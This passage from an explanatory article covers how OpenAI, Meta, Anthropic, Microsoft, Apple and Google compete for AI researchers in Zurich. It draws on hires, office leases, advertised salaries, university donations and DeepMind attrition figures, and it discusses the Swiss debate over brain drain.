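Other researchers moved on sooner or more often. Andrew Tulloch was leaving Meta in September 2026, after delaying his departure until the company launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta that August. By comparison, six months at OpenAI was short but not extraordinary, and Beyer's stay at Meta was fairly long.

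A year after Wang's appointment, Murphy wrote in the Financial Times that Muse Spark was Meta's most credible AI model yet, but reported lingering doubts that Wang could catch up with rivals. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of this is due to the three researchers from Zurich.

### The Zurich office without its founders

Some accounts of June 2025, such as TBPN Digest's *Meta poaches entire OpenAI Zurich office* (2025), claim that Meta hired the whole office. The TBPN piece is a machine-written summary of a talk show and garbles Zhai's name, so it is poor evidence for anything that isn't in the better reports.

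Those reports show only that Meta hired all the known founders. Whether anyone remained at the office the following week is unknown. Reuters wrote that the three "were all working" at the Zurich office, which doesn't rule out other employees. Gerut described them as the office's leaders and co-founders. Beyer's web page mentions establishing a research team as well as the office, which suggests that there were, or were meant to be, other members. None of these sources gives a headcount or names another employee.

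OpenAI kept a presence in Zurich. Its Swiss company was still on the commercial register in June 2026, though a company can stay registered with few or no staff.

A job advert from July 2026 is better evidence that people were working in the office. OpenAI advertised for a *Forward Deployed Engineer* based in Zurich, with three days a week in the office and help with relocation. The advert survives as a copy on a job board. A forward deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation, finds out what it needs and builds a system around OpenAI's models. The job could involve travel up to half the time.

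This work differs from what OpenAI announced in 2024. The person hired would work closely with the company's research team, among others, but those researchers could be in San Francisco or London. The advert therefore shows that OpenAI wanted engineers in Zurich to serve customers, but not whether any researchers worked alongside them.

OpenAI's larger plans for European research centred on London. In February 2026 it said it would make the city its biggest research hub outside San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*. It had about 30 researchers there, who had contributed to its coding assistant Codex and its model GPT-5.2. They were to be responsible for parts of the development of its most advanced models, including data, evaluation and alignment (making models behave as intended). OpenAI pledged more investment but did not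 say how much.

This time Chen praised Britain's "world-class talent" and its universities. Tech.eu's report gives Dublin as OpenAI's European headquarters and does not mention Zurich. OpenAI described London as the place where it would grow, which suggests that any research group in Zurich was small or a lower priority. OpenAI may still have been doing research in Switzerland, since a company can have smaller hubs besides its main one. The loss of the Zurich team was not necessarily the reason for choosing London, where OpenAI had done research since 2023 and already had a group to expand.

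The register and the advert show that the company was still in Zurich a year after June 2025, and the only work they describe is engineering for customers. None of this shows whether OpenAI's research there continued.

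## How AI companies compete for researchers in Zurich

Google and Apple both had AI researchers in Zurich before OpenAI arrived. Microsoft and Anthropic followed OpenAI within weeks, both hiring researchers from Google DeepMind. These companies say little about the size of their Zurich teams, so most of the evidence comes from appointments, leases, job adverts, LinkedIn profiles and university donations.

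### New offices with staff from Google

Apple was the next of these companies after Google to do AI research in Zurich. AppleInsider's *Apple has poached dozens of Google AI experts for its Zurich lab* recalls that the site reported on Apple's laboratory in 2017, when the lab was thought to be working on a car that Apple has since abandoned. The Financial Times published a fuller account in 2024, which Swissinfo also ran as *Apple targets Google staff to build artificial intelligence team*. Luc Van Gool, a professor at the Swiss federal technical university ETH Zurich, said the "Vision Lab" grew out of Apple's purchase of two local start-ups, the virtual reality company FaceShift and the image recognition company Fashwell. By 2024 Apple's Zurich staff were co-writing papers on models that take in both text and images. Apple was advertising generative AI jobs at two sites in the city, one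 of them so discreet that a neighbour hadn't known it was there.

The Financial Times counted at least 36 specialists whom Apple had hired from Google since 2018, but that figure covers the whole company, and most of Apple's AI team worked in California and Seattle. AppleInsider's headline places all of them in Zurich, but the count does not support that. Some of Apple's Zurich staff probably came from Google, given how close the two offices were, but the number is unknown.

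The evidence is much better for the winter of 2024–25, when three companies named the people they had hired:

| Company | Announcement | Hired from Google DeepMind | First field of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3–4 December 2024 | Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai | Multimodal models |
| Microsoft | Early February 2025 | Marco Tagliasacchi, Zalán Borsos, Matthias Minderer | Audio and vision |
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | Neil Houlsby | Multimodal models |

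*Microsoft's AI boss just raided Google* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, announced the Microsoft hires himself. Tagliasacchi and Borsos had built Audio Overviews, a Google feature that turns documents into a podcast. Minderer was to work on vision.

Minderer and Houlsby had written the Vision Transformer paper with OpenAI's three recruits. In little more than ten weeks, three competitors announced that they had hired five of that paper's twelve authors for Zurich. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's hiring was part of a pattern. It also suggests that the new offices had such similar research plans because each company was hiring from the same group of specialists.

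OpenAI's success may have encouraged Microsoft and Anthropic to recruit in Zurich. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, an article about later departures, notes that one prominent exit can lead to more. But recruiting senior researchers usually takes months, so both companies may well have been negotiating before December.

Anthropic's office is the closest parallel to OpenAI's. According to Davies, in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*, Houlsby had spent ten years at Google and was a senior staff research scientist and manager when he left. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called Zurich "a natural home" for the company's growth in Europe, in a statement that Greater Zurich Area published. Later in 2025, Anthropic described the office as small and focused on research. The company planned to add more than 100 jobs in Europe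 that year, mostly in Dublin and London.

Unlike OpenAI's Zurich office, Anthropic's still had its founder, Houlsby, in charge in November 2026, when the company was reported to be moving to much larger premises.

### Leases and staff counts

Anthropic has leased about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former main post office on the river Limmat, according to the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026) reports that the property consultancy Colliers announced early in November that it had let that amount of space to an unnamed international technology company. Tages-Anzeiger identified the company as Anthropic based on unnamed sources. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a 25 November 2026 update to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025). The size of the lease is therefore well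 established, but Anthropic is only the likely tenant.

The space has room for about 150 desks and should be ready in the first half of 2027. The Tages-Anzeiger found about 20 people who say on LinkedIn that they develop AI for Anthropic in Zurich, and about half of them had joined in the previous six months.

The figure of 20 is a LinkedIn count of Anthropic's AI developers in Zurich, not its whole team there. It misses anyone without an up-to-date profile and may include people who have left. The figure of 150 is an estimate by property experts of how many desks would fit in the office. Anthropic has not said how many people it intends to employ there, and a growing company often rents more space than it needs at first. *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026), an article in the newspaper Blick, instead gives 20 as the size of the whole team and says Anthropic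 wants to create 150 jobs.

Apple's expansion is larger. Inside IT's *Apple bezieht Grossbüro in Zürich* (2026) reported in October that the company had leased offices for 500 to 700 people in Altstetten, a district in the west of the city. The evidence is similar to that for Anthropic. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Bericht* that UBS, the bank whose property fund owns the building, mentioned an unnamed technology group and about 9,500 square metres in a June newsletter, and that several sources told the Tages-Anzeiger the tenant was Apple.

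Anthropic's estimated rent is about two million francs a year and Apple's is a little over two million, although Apple has almost four times the space. The estimate for Anthropic assumes the 800 francs per square metre that Colliers asked for smaller units in the building, so the real rent could be lower. Even so, Anthropic appears to be paying a lot for a central address.

Meta has also taken new offices in Zurich. These leases show that American technology companies expect to employ more people in the city, but not how many of them will be AI researchers. Apple's new desks could go to hardware engineers or to staff who already work elsewhere in Zurich.

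### What the advertised pay leaves out

In spring 2026 Anthropic advertised for research engineers and scientists in Zurich at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year. IamExpat's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026), a copy of the advert that includes the salary range, is dated 23 April. Benn compares the range with the average for AI engineers in Switzerland, which is about 113,600 francs according to the job portal Swissdevjobs. Anthropic's range runs from about two and a half times that average to almost six times.

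The pay range is better evidence than most of the figures that circulated about Meta's offers, because Anthropic published it. But it does not show what anyone was paid, and it may be out of date. Anthropic was recruiting in Zurich again in November 2026 but no longer stated the pay.

The range is wide because it covers many kinds of candidate. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* requires at least a bachelor's degree, with the required experience depending on the level of the job. Few recruits are likely to get the maximum. Mike Schwede, an AI consultant, said that jobs at the top typically require a doctorate and original publications, according to The Local (2026).

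The advert labels the figures "Annual Salary", so employees probably receive shares as well. It also offers to match employees' donations of equity, which implies that some of them own shares. Early employees' shares could be worth far more than their salaries, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest flotation in history. In June, Axios had listed the prospect of a flotation as an advantage for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic can no longer offer new recruits pre-flotation shares, but OpenAI still can if it has not yet floated.

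The Swiss average is also a poor guide to how hard companies compete on pay. It covers AI engineers in general, many of whom presumably build products on existing models. Someone who can train a frontier model would be choosing between Anthropic and employers such as Google, Apple or Meta, and the coverage does not include what those companies pay in Zurich. Anthropic's American job adverts are a more useful comparison. For a developer in New York with no management duties, the company offered 305,000 to 385,000 dollars, which Benn converts to 254,000 to 321,000 francs. The lower part of the Zurich range is therefore close to what Anthropic pays in the United States, though very high for Switzerland.

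Michael Siegenthaler, a Swiss economics professor, told The Local that "a veritable bidding war" seemed to have broken out and that he did not find the salaries unrealistic. The same article cites the 2026 AI Index Report, which ranked Switzerland first in the world with 110.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants, or roughly 10,000 people in a country of about nine million. Even with that many, companies could be bidding against each other if they want only a small fraction of them. Anthropic's advert is for a team that trains large models and works mainly on images and other non-text data, the same specialism OpenAI sought in 2024.

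### Recruiting through ETH Zurich

Hiring experienced people from a competitor is expensive, and companies also try to reach researchers before they finish their studies. At ETH Zurich, they fund research, offer internships and provide mentors for students, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Neue Zürcher Zeitung.

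Google's recruiting efforts are the best documented. In 2026 it gave 500,000 francs to the ETH AI Center, ETH Zurich's institute for AI research. Google funded three doctoral researchers and provided them with mentors. It also meets potential recruits at hackathons (short programming competitions) and other events through GDG on Campus Zurich, a student club in Google's worldwide network of developer groups.

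The donation is less than the top annual salary Anthropic advertises for a researcher. It is a cheap way for Google to become familiar to students who will soon be choosing an employer, but it also pays for research that the university might not otherwise do. The size of the gift does not show which purpose mattered more to Google.

### The argument over Swiss talent

Critics of this recruitment argue that Switzerland trains some of the world's best AI researchers, at ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL in Lausanne, and then loses them to American companies. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung calls this a brain drain. The critics say these researchers could have developed Swiss AI technology, and that without them the country depends more on foreign systems and has less digital sovereignty, or control over the technology it relies on.

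Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center, broadly agrees. He told the newspaper that a large share of the centre's graduates go to big technology companies, which he considers a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty. But he was describing one centre, and according to the newspaper there are no exact figures on how many graduates join these companies. It is also unclear how many of those who join leave the country.

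The main argument for foreign laboratories is that they keep researchers in Zurich. Before they opened there, a graduate who wanted to work on a frontier model might have had to move to California. Some still do, but others join the same companies' Swiss offices, where they pay Swiss taxes and can work with the universities. Beyer, for example, stayed in the city both times he changed employers. The offices also attract people from abroad. Houlsby and Minderer earned their doctorates in Britain and the United States, and Beyer and Kolesnikov also earned theirs outside Switzerland, so the country did not pay for the doctoral training of any of the four.

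The reply is convincing about where researchers live, but Krause is concerned about whom they work for. Despite the donations and mentoring, a researcher in Anthropic's or Google's Zurich office is still building an American company's model, and that company decides who may use it.

Researchers could eventually bring what they learned into Swiss companies, but there is little evidence of this so far. Of 112 former DeepMind employees who had launched start-ups since the second quarter of 2025, 70 did so in the United States, 28 in Britain and only two in Switzerland (Chandler, 2026, *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*). Part of the gap must reflect how many more DeepMind staff work in London and California. Another difficulty is that foreign companies can buy successful local start-ups, as Apple did with FaceShift and Fashwell.

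Switzerland loses considerably if these people would otherwise have founded or joined Swiss AI companies, but it gains from the foreign offices if they would have moved to California or never come to Zurich. Nobody has the figures on graduates' careers that would help settle this.

### How much Google has lost

The most detailed figures on Google DeepMind's staff come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of engineers and scientists. Zeki shared its analysis exclusively with Fortune, which published the figures on 27 August 2026 in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, so it may have undercounted the total.

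Worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two, so it was still growing but found it much harder to attract and keep people. Of those who had left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left.

Nolan also reports a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models, because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Those percentages don't show that the number of specialists fell. If DeepMind hired 200 people while 100 left, it gained about 31 of these specialists and lost about 19. Their share of the staff may have fallen, and those who left may have been more experienced, but DeepMind probably had more of them at the end of the year than at the start.

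Zeki found that DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Part of that fall comes from growth in the market. Zeki put hiring growth across the sector at 23% a year. If that rate also held in this region, 100 hires in the first period would have become about 186 in the last, and DeepMind's hires would have fallen from 49 to about 35, a drop of less than a third. Nolan names Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI as the main beneficiaries.

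*Microsoft Poaches Google's DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Microsoft had hired around two dozen DeepMind staff in a few months, but neither this figure nor those above are specific to Zurich. Google also hires from its competitors. *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (Bloomberg, 2026) lists DeepMind among the places where staff leaving Apple have gone.

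Seven researchers in Zurich are known to have joined OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic in the winter of 2024–25. Seven is a minimum, since companies tend to announce only their prominent hires, and we can't calculate what fraction Google lost without knowing how many AI researchers it employs in the city. Google could fairly easily hire seven other researchers, but it would find it much harder to replace the five who co-wrote the Vision Transformer paper, several of whom had worked together for years.
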